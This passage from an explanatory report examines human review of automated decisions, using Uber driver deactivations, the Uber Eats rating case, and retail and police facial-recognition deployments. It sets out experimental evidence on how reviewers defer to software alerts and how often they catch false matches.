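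Uber disputes most of this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never permanently deactivated those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation for any reason, including low ratings. It also said its policies provide for human review and let drivers challenge a suspension.

These replies differ in weight. If people did take the permanent decisions about low ratings, the authority got a basic fact wrong, and a court would next have to ask whether those reviews were more than a token. The 2023 judgment suggests that Uber would need case records to show that they were. The point about brief suspensions is legal, because the dispute is over whether the effect was serious, not whether software imposed them. Duration matters under the 2018 guidelines, but "usually brief" could describe an hour on a quiet afternoon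 or several days before the rent is due, and a court could reasonably find that only the second falls within Article 22. The argument that an organisation may suspend first because fraud is urgent is separate and depends on finding an exception to the prohibition.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine equals about €6.5 million for each of those drivers. But the count covers only one year out of five and excludes everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud, so it is a poor measure of how many people the violations affected. The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025.

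Uber said it would appeal on the day the fine became public, and no outcome was known in early December 2026. Appeals often reduce or overturn large privacy fines, so the amount is less likely to stand than the authority's view of temporary suspensions, though a court could reject that view too.

### Reviewers who could consider only five things

Nobody doubted that people had reviewed Uber Eats' decision to deactivate Umair Ayyub, who delivered food in Canberra. Uber Eats deactivated him on 8 July 2025 because his satisfaction rating had fallen below 85%. He had made over 5,800 deliveries and more than 18,000 trips as an Uber driver, and Uber Eats had no recorded complaint about a defective order. On 10 April 2026, a three-member bench of the Fair Work Commission, Australia's employment tribunal, ruled that the deactivation was unfair and ordered Uber Eats to reactivate him.

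Customers and restaurants could rate a delivery with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. HCAMag's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* (2026) reports that only 7.2% of deliveries received any rating. At that rate, 100 rated trips correspond to roughly 1,400 deliveries. Of Ayyub's last 100 rated trips before the preliminary notice of deactivation, 20 had a thumbs down, nine of them with no reason given. One restaurant had complained that he had no delivery bag, but he testified that he always used one, and nobody challenged this.

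Software ran the process through the preliminary notice. Ayyub then sent his explanation to a review team in the Philippines or India. The reviewers read it but could consider only five prescribed matters, none of which covered his points about parking in Canberra, the traffic and the difficulty of delivering to apartment buildings.

They could also have asked whether the rating measured anything. Uber Eats had introduced the 85% threshold in late 2024 and told Ayyub about it only on 21 February 2025, but counted some earlier ratings against him. It combined a running total with a requirement of 85% over the last ten rated trips, and did not tell riders this. With ten ratings, 85% means at least nine thumbs up. If 90% of raters are happy with a rider, and their ratings are independent, the rider would still get at least two thumbs down in ten, and so fail the requirement by chance, about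 26% of the time (1 − 0.9^10 − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9). After his final warning, Ayyub's new ratings came to 85.7%, but the older ones kept his total below the threshold.

*Uber driver Michael was assaulted by passengers* (Ittimani, 2026), in the Guardian, reports that the bench found the reliance on the rating "illogical and arbitrary". An Uber spokesperson told the newspaper that the company never makes such decisions lightly. The ruling was based on a code on deactivation by digital platforms, which, according to HCAMag, the bench understood to require that a person weigh the reasons for and against deactivation. The Australian Government amended the code two months later through the *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Amendment Instrument 2026* (2026), so platforms need to check the current wording before relying on the details.

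Ayyub could have lost. A single member of the Commission had ruled against him in January, and two earlier decisions had found the 85% threshold reasonable. The riders in those two cases had represented themselves, but Ayyub had a union and a lawyer, who raised arguments that the Commission had not heard before. Other people whose deactivations were reviewed just as weakly may have lost because they had no lawyer.

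### Which proof was missing

The European test helps identify the fault in each review, although the Australian bench did not apply the GDPR. The decisions behind the 2026 fine aren't in the table because the Dutch authority found no reviewer whose work it could assess.

| Requirement | Uber's risk team, three drivers | Uber Eats' review team, Ayyub |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the outcome | The protocol allowed staff to rule out fraud. Uber gave no examples of staff doing so after talking to a driver. | Staff could not spare a rider for a reason outside the five matters. |
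| Competence | Uber did not make the reviewers' qualifications clear. | The ruling turned on other points. |
| All relevant data | The protocol required other facts. Uber did not show which facts staff had looked at. | The rules excluded parking, traffic and apartment buildings. |
| More than a token gesture | Not proved | A real step, but too narrow to answer Ayyub's defence |

In the Amsterdam case, Uber had a good written rule but no evidence that anyone followed it. More documentation would have helped Uber, provided the reviews had been real. In the Australian case, the tribunal knew what the reviewers were allowed to consider, and the problem was the rule itself, so more documentation could not have helped.

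In the Amsterdam case, the most direct proof would have been records for the three drivers showing what the reviewer looked at beyond the software's output, what it showed and why it settled the matter. Uber could also have said how many of the drivers flagged by ERAF its team had cleared. A high share, like the German passenger unit's 59%, would have supported its account, but a low share could have meant either that reviewers deferred to the software or that the software was usually right. Uber would then have had to show that its fraud alerts were accurate, perhaps by having other staff reinvestigate a sample without seeing the software's conclusion.

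Authority is the easiest requirement for a company to meet on paper. Ayyub's reviewers could presumably reject a deactivation, but only on grounds within the five matters. If a rider's explanation had fallen within those matters, the same team might have reviewed the case properly. Whether a checkpoint is a token can therefore depend on whose case is being reviewed, and a company that tests its process only on the cases its manual covers will not notice the problem.

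A company could argue that fixed lists keep reviewers consistent. Without them, one rider might keep an account by writing a moving letter while another with the same record loses it. The Court of Justice accepted a version of this argument when it required clear criteria for reviewing passenger matches. The two rulings are compatible because criteria can set how much weight a reviewer gives to heavy traffic without excluding it. A list can also end with an open category for any other relevant fact, which the reviewer has to explain in writing. This makes decisions somewhat less consistent and each case slower to review, but without it the reviewer has to ignore any relevant fact that nobody foresaw when the list was written.

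## What happened when shops put staff between a face match and a ban?

Uber's reviewers worked from files in an office. In a shop with live facial recognition, which compares each visitor's face with a watch list, the reviewer has much less time because the visitor is already inside. An employee, rather than software, also has to enforce the ban by finding the person among the customers and asking them to leave. Even if the reviewer judges the match correctly, the employee can still ask the wrong shopper to leave.

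Three deployments of facial recognition in shops are documented well enough to compare. Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group, ran a trial in 2024. Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used the technology from 2012 to 2020. Facewatch, a British company, supplies it to Sainsbury's and many other chains.

| | Foodstuffs | Rite Aid | Facewatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path of an alert | From the software to staff in the store | From the software to an employee's phone | Through two algorithms and a human check, then to the shop |
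| Who reviews it | Two trained employees | The employee who receives it | A person at the verification stage and, according to Sainsbury's, a trained manager |
| Who acts on it | Store staff | Usually the same employee | Store staff |
| Evidence of outcomes | Store notes, some of them unclear | At first none, later an entry for about a third of alerts | Company statements and press reports on single cases |

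### Foodstuffs: two employees for each match

The Foodstuffs trial ran in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024. Stores did not share their watch lists, which covered only people who had behaved in a seriously harmful way, particularly violent offenders. Staff could not add children or anyone they thought vulnerable to the lists. When the software reported a match, two trained employees had to confirm it, the same number that the EU's AI Act will require for remote identification.

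The cameras scanned 225,972,004 faces, counting repeat visits, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025), a summary of the New Zealand regulator's findings. These scans produced 1,742 alerts, about one for every 130,000 scans, and staff confirmed 1,208 of the alerts (69%). The average store had an alert about every three days, so staff were not rushing through a queue.

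During the trial, Foodstuffs raised the threshold for an alert from 90% to 92.5%. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner describes this number as the likelihood that the two images match, but the share of alerts that are correct also depends on how many shoppers are on the list. Nearly everyone who walks into a supermarket is not on it, so even very rare resemblances between strangers can make up a large share of the alerts. Staff confirmed 69% of alerts, well below the 90% or more that a literal reading of the score would imply. Some of the other 534 alerts may have been correct too, for instance if the person left before anyone could check.

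Despite the double check, staff approached nine people they had mistaken for someone else and asked two of them to leave, according to a news summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In December 2024, a woman staff had wrongly removed from a supermarket in Rotorua took her case to New Zealand's Human Rights Review Tribunal, arguing that the technology was discriminatory.

Nine errors are 0.7% of the confirmed matches. The share of approaches that went wrong could be higher, since staff may not have approached everyone they confirmed. The count also depends on somebody having noticed and recorded the mistake, and the stores' records were patchy. The critic Sagen, in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, draws these figures from the regulator's full report:

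- In up to 13 cases, by the regulator's estimate, verification failed. Either staff approached someone before two authorised employees had checked the match, or they found out afterwards that they had the wrong person.
- In 31 cases, staff clearly approached someone, but the notes did not record whether the match was right.
- In 73 cases, the notes left both points unclear.

The first group is consistent with the nine mistaken approaches because it also includes breaches of procedure, and an employee who skips the second check may still approach the right person. Sagen adds all three groups together and first calls the total of 117 "potential" failures, but later drops the qualification. It should have stayed, because a missing note doesn't show whether staff made a mistake. Sagen counts 1,736 alerts, six fewer than the regulator's summary, which makes no practical difference. The known failures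 come to at most 0.7% of these alerts. If every unclear case were also a failure, the share would be 6.7%. The 31 approaches without a recorded match matter most, because in those cases an employee did confront somebody.

The Privacy Commissioner concluded that the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act. Scanning every visitor was highly intrusive, but the safeguards reduced the intrusion to an acceptable level. The finding covers only the trial. Before making the system permanent or extending it to more stores, Foodstuffs had to update its documented processes and system settings, because even in a closely watched trial they did not match what happened in practice.

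The Commissioner also considered the human check essential because the software came from overseas and might be less accurate for Māori and Pacific people. That reasoning holds only if employees correct the software's bias without adding their own. The trial could not settle this because, as Sagen points out, nobody could count misidentifications by ethnicity from the stores' records.

Sagen also questions the regulator's independence, because it had recommended the trial and commented on the safeguards before judging them. Foodstuffs paid the firm that evaluated the results, yet the firm reached at least one conclusion that was awkward for its client. In a passage Sagen quotes, it judged that facial recognition most likely raises the chance of false approaches, simply because staff approach more people. Employees who rely on memory also confront the wrong customers at times, but a system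 that prompts many more approaches can add to the number of wrong ones even if its reviewers are careful.

There were few known errors, but it is hard to say how much the second employee's check contributed to that, because Foodstuffs also kept short lists of serious offenders, did not share them between stores, used a higher match threshold and was being watched by a regulator. A fair test would have had one employee check some alerts and two check others.

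### Rite Aid: "bad match" reports that changed nothing

Rite Aid's procedure also included a human check. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued the company in December 2023. The complaint (FTC, 2023) alleges that employees received each alert on a company phone, with the watch-list photo, a new photo from the store's camera and an instruction to follow if they believed the match was accurate. For most people on the list, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

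No court decided whether these allegations were true, because Rite Aid settled the case. The company said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations about facial recognition. Many of the allegations, however, rest on the company's own records and those of its suppliers.

Reviewers had little information or training to help them judge a match. The software calculated a confidence score for each match, but the alerts generally did not show it. Rite Aid's policy provided for one to two hours of training, but the company almost never verified that employees had received it. The training materials mostly explained how to use the app and did not teach employees how to compare two faces. Employees were supposed to call out the listed person's name before asking anyone to leave. This would have been a useful test, but by July 2020 most entries had no first or last name. Staff recorded thousands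 of cases in which they asked someone to leave because of an entry without a name.

In one incident, the software matched a Black woman to a photo that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". The employees called the police and asked the woman to leave before they realised the mistake. Seeing the difference between the two women takes no training, so the employees probably acted before looking at the photos properly. In another case, staff stopped and searched an eleven-year-old girl.

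Employees also went further than their instructions. For some entries, the instruction was to observe the person or provide customer service. Between December 2019 and July 2020, staff who responded to alerts for these entries recorded asking the customer to leave more often than observing them. These customers could be wrongly excluded even when the match was correct, because the company had not asked staff to exclude them.

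Rite Aid's first system had no way to record what came of an alert. A later one let employees "resolve" each alert, for example by marking it as a "Bad Match" or noting that they had asked the customer to leave. Company policy required employees to resolve every alert, but Rite Aid did not enforce this, and about two thirds went unresolved between December 2019 and July 2020. The remaining third included thousands of false alerts. We can't calculate a reliable error rate from these entries, because staff may have been more likely to report mistakes that annoyed them or less likely to report ones that embarrassed them.

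The reports that employees did file had little effect. In May 2020, a store in the Bronx added a photo to the list that produced over 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of all alerts across the chain. More than 99% of the photo's alerts came from stores in or near Los Angeles, on the other side of the country. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and although every recorded outcome was "Bad Match", Rite Aid kept the photo on the list.

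If 1,000 alerts were about 5% of the total, there were roughly 20,000 alerts in those weeks. The list held at least tens of thousands of people, so the average entry produced about one alert or fewer, while this entry produced 1,000. Deleting its photo would have prevented more false alerts than any amount of care by the employees in Los Angeles.

Another entry, from Norfolk, Virginia, drew over 100 "Bad Match" reports, but at other times employees barred customers from stores because of alerts for the same entry. An employee in Detroit who received such an alert apparently had no warning that colleagues had already rejected dozens like it. Each reviewer judged the alert without that history, the most useful information the company held.

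The settlement bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. According to the FTC, the company would have to prove any other automated biometric security system accurate before using it, and shut it down if there was reason to believe that its errors contributed to a risk of harm. Rite Aid would also have to notify in writing anyone it adds to such a system or acts against. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2024) entered the court record that February.

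### Facewatch: the right alert and the wrong shopper

Facewatch separates the review of a match from the shop's response to it. Its system runs each match through two algorithms and then a human check before alerting the shop, Scottish Grocer (2026) reports. Asian Trader reports that, by the company's own count, Facewatch sends more than 50,000 alerts a month to thousands of British shops.

A security guard and two managers surrounded Warren Rajah in an aisle of the Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle, south London. Paul reports for the radio station LBC, in *Sainsbury’s apologises after kicking innocent man out of supermarket*, that staff told Rajah the facial recognition system had flagged him and escorted him out. The system had flagged another shopper. Facewatch later confirmed that Rajah was not in its database and that it had never sent an alert about him. To find this out, he had to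 send the company his photograph and a picture of his passport. The incident happened in February 2026, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected*.

Six months later, on 6 August, Matt Arnold was at a self-service checkout in the East Dulwich branch, waiting for an employee to approve a purchase of alcohol. Two managers came instead and told him he could not be served because of an incident "earlier in the week". Facewatch said it had sent a "correct alert" that the store then mishandled (Asian Trader, *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*). Sainsbury's apologised, and the store stopped receiving alerts while the company looked into the case.

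Rajah's case shows how a correct review can still lead staff to exclude the wrong person. The reviewer compares the watch-list picture with the camera picture and decides whether they show the same person. If they do, an employee takes the alert and looks for that person, who may have moved to another aisle, taken off a coat or left. The employee has to match a picture to one of perhaps forty customers, and neither the algorithms nor the first reviewer can check this second identification.

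Even after a reviewer confirms a match, staff can pick out the wrong person if the reviewer passes on a description and somebody else has to find the person it fits. An online service hardly has this problem. When a reviewer confirms that the Lisbon log-in was a theft, the block applies to one account number, so the software can't mistake another customer for that account. A locked turnstile also avoids the problem, because it stays shut in front of the person at the camera.

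Staff can approach the wrong person because a confirmed match is wrong or because they pick out someone other than the person in the alert. If these errors are independent and rare, the probability of approaching the wrong person is about the sum of their probabilities. Facewatch advertises an "operational accuracy" of up to 99.98%. If this means that 99.98% of alerts are correct, 50,000 alerts would include ten wrong ones. Suppose staff act on every alert and pick the wrong customer once in a thousand times. They would then add fifty wrong approaches, five times as many as the matching errors cause. The one-in-a-thousand rate is only an illustration, but with a rate like that, even a perfect matching system might leave most wrongful removals in place.

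Facewatch's 99.98% figure probably describes the matches left after a review, since the company presents it as the result of checking matches. It therefore can't be compared with the 69% in New Zealand, which is the share of alerts that survived human review. Arnold worried that even a small error rate would affect many people when millions visit Sainsbury's each week. He put the rate at 0.2%, ten times too high, but his reasoning would be sound if the figure applied to every face scanned. With as many scans as in the Foodstuffs trial, an error rate of 0.02% would mean about 45,000 false alerts.

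Having the same staff review a match and act on it would avoid one hand-over, but Rite Aid did that and still removed the wrong people. Both companies seem to have lacked a check at the moment staff approached someone. The camera's new picture shows what the listed person is wearing that day, so an employee can compare clothes as well as faces. Staff can also ask for a name if the watch list has one. Arnold had just scanned a loyalty card, so the managers might have been able to identify him before they spoke to him.

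### When the watch list is wrong

Some British cases have a different cause. In April 2025, staff at a B&M store in Cardiff told Byron Long, 66, that he was barred for stealing goods worth £75. *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post that collects such incidents, reports that he had bought a £7 packet of cat treats on the visit in question and that the store's video confirmed he had paid. The post also reports that staff at a Home Bargains in Chester told Ian Clayton, 67, to leave in February 2026. He learned only by formally requesting his data that someone had wrongly linked him to a shoplifting incident.

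If these accounts are right, the software may have recognised both men correctly. In that case, a reviewer who compared the pictures carefully would have confirmed the match. The mistake was in the accusation attached to the picture, which the review of the match did not cover.

Mistakes of this kind can spread from one shop to others. Shops that use Facewatch report incidents themselves. According to a 2022 complaint to the UK's data protection regulator, as summarised by SmarterArticles, the company shared entries with other subscribers nearby, within eight miles in London and up to 46 miles in very rural areas. Staff in a shop that receives a shared entry did not see the incident, so they have little chance of noticing that the accusation is false. The stores in the New Zealand trial did not share their lists, so a false entry could cause trouble in only one store.

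Shops have deliberately put innocent people on watch lists for "malicious reasons", according to a former security guard cited in Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026). Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology, and one guard's account doesn't show how common the practice is. But any system that lets a shop accuse someone without telling them is open to this abuse, and a later check that the faces match doesn't protect the person accused.

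### Does "human error" explain it?

Sainsbury's and Facewatch blamed human error for what happened to Rajah and Arnold, and Facewatch reportedly gave the same explanation for Long. In Rajah's case, the explanation seems correct but incomplete. Both companies say the alert concerned someone else, and no published account contradicts them.

Arnold's case is less clear. A "correct alert" could mean two things, and the companies' statements fit both. Either could be called "human error", but they need different fixes. Another person on the watch list may have been in the store and the managers picked out Arnold by mistake, in which case the store needs a better way to find the person in the alert. Or the camera may have correctly matched Arnold to an entry that should not have had his picture, in which case somebody needs to correct the watch list.

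Facewatch went further in Rajah's case and said that its system "did not play any part" in staff approaching him, as GB News' *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store* reports. This is true only if "system" means the matching software. Staff surrounded Rajah while looking for a shoplifter, and they were looking only because Facewatch had alerted them that one was in the store.

The explanation is also hard to reconcile with how the companies defend the technology. In the same statement that attributed Arnold's removal to human error, Sainsbury's reassured customers that "every match is reviewed by a trained manager". If trained people are the safeguard against the software's mistakes, their own mistakes should count in any figure for how well the whole process works, but the 99.98% figure excludes them.

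Few cases of shops wrongly flagging people are known, but there must be more, because it is unlikely that everyone wrongly thrown out of a shop contacts a campaign group. Big Brother Watch said in May 2026 that it had been in contact with 21 such people over the past year. Facewatch sent 49,372 alerts in October 2025, up 75% on a year earlier, according to Biometric Update. At that pace, 21 people in a year would be about one for every 28,000 alerts. Nobody can say how much higher the real number is without records of whom staff approached and whether it was the right person. The Foodstuffs trial kept such records and found nine mistaken approaches among 1,208 confirmed matches, about one in 134. The two systems differ too much to assume that the British rate is similar, but the comparison suggests that the 21 known cases are a poor guide to it.

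In practice, the explanation should above all lead to the right repair. After a complaint, Sainsbury's asks Facewatch to suspend alerts to the store while it investigates, and may give staff more training. Training can help if managers don't know how to compare a customer with a picture. It helps much less if the picture reaches them after the person has walked away, and not at all if the watch list is wrong. Two removals at the same chain within six months are too few to prove a fault in the procedure, but Sainsbury's should still look for one. The chain plans to expand the technology from 55 shops to 200, according to Big Brother Watch's *Sainsbury’s to expand live facial recognition use to 200 shops* (2026), so even an unchanged error rate would put more people in Rajah's position.

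### Alerts that go straight to the police

In the summer of 2026, Facewatch announced that it would also alert the police when "the most serious offenders" enter a participating shop. *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026) reports that the launch was due in the autumn and that the alerts would take four seconds on average. According to Biometric Update, the company's alerts had taken an average of nine seconds in January, and it planned to test the police alerts first with shops that already used its system. Civil liberties groups called the plan a "dangerous escalation".

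According to SmarterArticles, Facewatch began testing a related service on 23 October that compiles incident reports, video and witness statements into case files for participating police forces. The company declined to name the forces.

The four seconds are hard to reconcile with a thorough review. If they run from the camera's picture to the alert, and a person checks every match in that time, the reviewer has less than four seconds on average. That may be enough to spot that two faces are obviously different, as in the case of the Black woman and the blonde photo, but not to read why someone is on the list or consider whether the accusation is sound. If the four seconds start only after the human check, the reviewer may have longer, but the figure then understates how long the police wait.

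Speed has some value when a violent offender walks in, but officers usually need minutes to arrive. Another thirty seconds of review would delay them only slightly and could stop some from setting out for the wrong person. The hand-over problem would also be harder for officers than for the shop's staff, because they would arrive later and might have to pick out a stranger from a picture. They can also arrest the person they pick.

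## How often do reviewers catch a wrong signal?

A reviewer can approve a false alert without checking it, or check it carefully and still get it wrong. The customer loses access either way, so the most direct measure of a checkpoint is its *catch rate*, the share of false alerts that reviewers reject. The override rate, the share of all alerts that reviewers reject, can't replace it because it doesn't show whether the rejected alerts were false. If a tenth of the alerts are false and a reviewer rejects a tenth, the reviewer may have caught all of the false alerts or none of them.

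Calculating a catch rate requires knowing which alerts were false, and organisations seldom find out. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments where researchers knew the right answers, and most of those experiments are about faces.

### Why reviewers go along with the software

Carelessness is one cause of rubber-stamping, but conscientious reviewers also have reasons to follow the software. If 95% of alerts are correct and the reviewer has no information that the software lacks, confirming every alert is sensible, even though it makes the review useless. Another reason is automation bias, where a reviewer follows the software despite being able to see the error. The EDPS cites an example from medicine, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were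 susceptible too.

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first answer or number you see and adjust it too little. A reviewer who reads "fraud risk: 92" before opening the file may take a new phone as further evidence of theft, although customers often buy new phones. A colleague's opinion can have the same effect as an automated score.

Fear of blame also encourages reviewers to agree with the signal. If a reviewer clears a log-in that turns out to be a theft, the record shows who cleared it. But a customer may never complain about a false alert that the reviewer confirmed, and the reviewer can always cite the score as justification.

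Reviewers who see only a score have no grounds for rejecting it. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, list over-reliance, too little time and too little knowledge as reasons why overseers may fail to correct a system. They still think human review is better than none, at least from a regulator's point of view.

### Comparing strangers' faces

People are not good at comparing strangers' faces, although they expect to be because they recognise their friends so easily. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested thirty Sydney Passport Office staff at their own desks. Each officer met a series of students. For each student, a laptop showed either a photo of that student taken a few days earlier or a photo of another student, and the officer had ten seconds to decide whether the photo matched the person. The officers rejected 6% of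 the valid photos and accepted 14% of the false ones.

The officers caught 86% of impostors and missed 14%. For someone wrongly matched to a ban list, those misses matter more than the opposite error, because a reviewer who mistakes two people for one confirms the false alert. The test was also easier than it could have been, because the photos were recent and the experimenters had to pick each impostor from a pool of only 17 people, which limited how close a likeness they could find.

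The officers had done the job for more than eight years on average, but the longest-serving were no more accurate than recent recruits. On a standard test with 40 pairs of photos, the officers scored 79%, while the norm for the general population is 81%. Nearly all of them had taken a short course in comparing faces feature by feature, but White and colleagues concluded that such training was not effective. They also point out that officers rarely learn whether a decision was right, so the same mistake can go uncorrected for years.

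Software makes the comparison harder because it searches a large database for the most similar faces. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this with real Australian passport photos in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. Participants saw an applicant's photo above eight candidates the software had selected from more than a million images. They had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or answer that nobody matched. Half of the lists contained an older photo of the applicant.

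| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who check such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Answering "nobody" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport officers scored, but would have missed every duplicate application. The test is harder than checking a single match in a shop, because reviewers had to compare eight lookalikes and the adults' photos were taken nearly ten years apart on average. The results apply more directly to passport offices and to police who search a database for a suspect. Even there, real fraud is far rarer than in the test, where half the lists contained a match, and rare targets are easier to miss.

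The examiners did better mainly because they picked the wrong face less often. When the applicant was on the list, they overlooked the match as often as everyone else. Avoiding false matches would be a useful skill at a checkpoint, where choosing the wrong face can deny an innocent person access. But it isn't clear how the examiners acquired it. They had more training and spent more of the day comparing faces, and they may also have learned from feedback and from each other. Less able colleagues may also have left the job.

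Individual passport staff scored from 20% to 85%, and length of service did not explain the difference. Both papers therefore recommend choosing reviewers by testing them. The recommendation is plausible because people who do well on one face-matching test tend to do well when they repeat it, and training with feedback has so far brought only modest gains. Neither study measured what happens when an office selects its staff this way.

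### When the answer comes with the picture

The passport officers in Sydney had to decide without a suggested answer. A reviewer at a checkpoint usually knows the software's answer, because the software only raises an alert when it finds a match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how such an answer affected 376 volunteers in Maryland, excluding 33 who misjudged an easy pair of celebrity faces.

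The volunteers judged twelve difficult pairs of faces on paper, without a time limit. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed either to a computer or to another human. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

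| Label | Two different people judged to be the same | One person correctly judged to be the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |

Volunteers' catch rate was 75% with the label "same person", which is in effect the label on every face-match alert, and 81% without a label. The difference between the two labels is well established statistically, but the comparison with the unlabelled group is less certain. Even at face value, these rates mean that volunteers made about three quarters as many errors without a label, so the difficulty of the task caused more errors than deference to the label did.

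Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such judgements, can show how the label worked. Let *H* be the share of same-person pairs that people judge to be the same, and *F* the share of different-person pairs that they judge to be the same. The function *z* converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Two numbers then describe a group of reviewers:

- sensitivity, or how well they tell faces apart: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
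- criterion, or how much resemblance they require before answering "same": *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The volunteers' sensitivity, or ability to tell matching faces from non-matching ones, was 1.38 with the label "different people" and 1.24 with "same person", a difference that could be due to chance. Their criterion for declaring a match fell from 0.27 with the first label to 0.05 with the second. Howard and colleagues infer that the volunteers were still paying attention to the faces but required less resemblance when they had already been told that the faces matched. Telling reviewers to look more carefully may therefore not remove the effect.

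An earlier experiment supports this. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people labels from a fictitious algorithm that was right in 60% of cases, wrong in 20% and undecided in the rest. Wrong labels lowered accuracy, and people followed the labels even when told to ignore them.

Howard and colleagues also found that the label swayed volunteers about as much whether it supposedly came from a computer or a human, even though more of them distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18%) than a computer's (8%). This looks more like anchoring than a special faith in machines. Where a rule requires two reviewers, the second may therefore follow the first as readily as they would follow the software. Even without that influence, the gain from a second person can be limited. Howard and colleagues describe an experiment by Dowsett and Burton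 in which pairs did better than individuals working alone, but no better than the more able member of the pair.

Reviewers could rely on the algorithm more at a shop door or a border than they did in a quiet room. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people relied more on the algorithm's decision when masks made the faces harder to compare. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) reports the same when people have to hurry.

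Face recognition software can still help reviewers. Modern systems are often much more accurate than the average person, and the 2025 paper describes earlier experiments in which help from a real system improved people's accuracy. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) found that the software helped people notice rare impostors, though it could also bias them. A person and software working together can do better than either alone if the person corrects the software's errors and otherwise accepts its help. The few experiments on such teams suggest that people are not very good at telling when the software is right and when it is wrong.

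### Police officers judging live matches

Volunteers with a paper questionnaire have little at stake, whereas the officers whom Fussey and Murray (2019) observed for *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* had to decide whether to stop someone in the street. The researchers attended six operations between June 2018 and February 2019. Cameras compared passers-by with a watch list, officers in a control room judged each match, and colleagues outside stopped the person and checked their identity, sometimes with a fingerprint scanner. These checks showed whether the officers had been right, which makes the study unusually valuable.

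The software produced 42 alerts that could be analysed. Officers rejected 16 and tried to act on 26. They lost four people in the crowd and stopped 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person.

Nobody checked the identities of the people in the 16 rejected matches. If all 16 were false alerts, the officers caught 16 out of at least 30, a catch rate of at most 53%, well below the passport officers' 86% and the 75% of Howard's volunteers. The number of alerts is small, and the officers had to judge lookalikes chosen by software while the person was walking away. No comparison group judged the same faces without an alert, so we can't tell how many errors came from deference to the alert and how many from the difficulty of the task.

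The change in the officers' behaviour over time does suggest deference. In the first two operations they accepted all five alerts, all of which were wrong. Early briefings had told them never to rely on an alert alone, but an officer also assured them that the technology was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". The first rejection came midway through the third operation, when the software matched a passer-by to a much older woman. From that operation on, officers rejected 16 of 37 alerts, and Fussey and Murray noticed them growing more confident in their own judgement. Some of these rejections were easy, such as the two where the software had matched people of different sexes.

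The procedure also favoured a stop. Officers in the control room sometimes radioed a description to colleagues on the street while still discussing a match, to avoid losing the person. Each time, those colleagues tried to stop the person, even when the officers in the control room later decided the match wasn't credible. When officers in the control room disagreed, the policy was to intervene. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene".

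In the last operation, officers outside received the alerts on their phones at the same time as the control room. This was meant to add a second check, but the officers often overruled the control room's decisions to leave a person alone and never overruled a decision to stop someone. They made the decisive choice to stop someone at least five times, and three of those five stops were mistakes.

Adding a second reviewer who can order a stop alone makes a false alert more likely to lead to a stop. Suppose each of two reviewers independently catches 75% of false alerts. If either can order a stop, both must reject the match to prevent one, so they catch only 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of false alerts. If both must confirm the match before a stop, they let through only 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, and catch 94%. Real reviewers' errors are not independent, since the same lookalike can fool both, but the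 direction of the effect is the same.

The other two of the five extra stops led to the arrest of wanted people, and in one of these cases the control room had rejected the match. In Soho, an officer hurried out to stop someone while colleagues were starting to conclude from an apparent age difference that the software was wrong. The match was correct, and it was the only one verified as correct that day. A more cautious procedure would have stopped fewer innocent people but also missed some wanted people.

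Shops have much the same arrangement of camera, reviewer and staff on the floor, so these observations apply to them better than the laboratory results do. But a police officer can check a fingerprint before taking further action, whereas shop staff may remove the person without a similar check.

Urquhart and Miranda (2021), in *Policing faces*, interviewed 26 frontline British officers and found concern and scepticism about live facial recognition. Officers who express scepticism in an interview may still trust an alert when it comes in. The Maryland volunteers distrusted human judges more, yet a human label still influenced them.

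### Reviewers who ignore the system

Reviewers sometimes reject a signal. The German passenger unit discarded 59% of its cases in 2025, and in some experiments people rejected good advice as well as bad.

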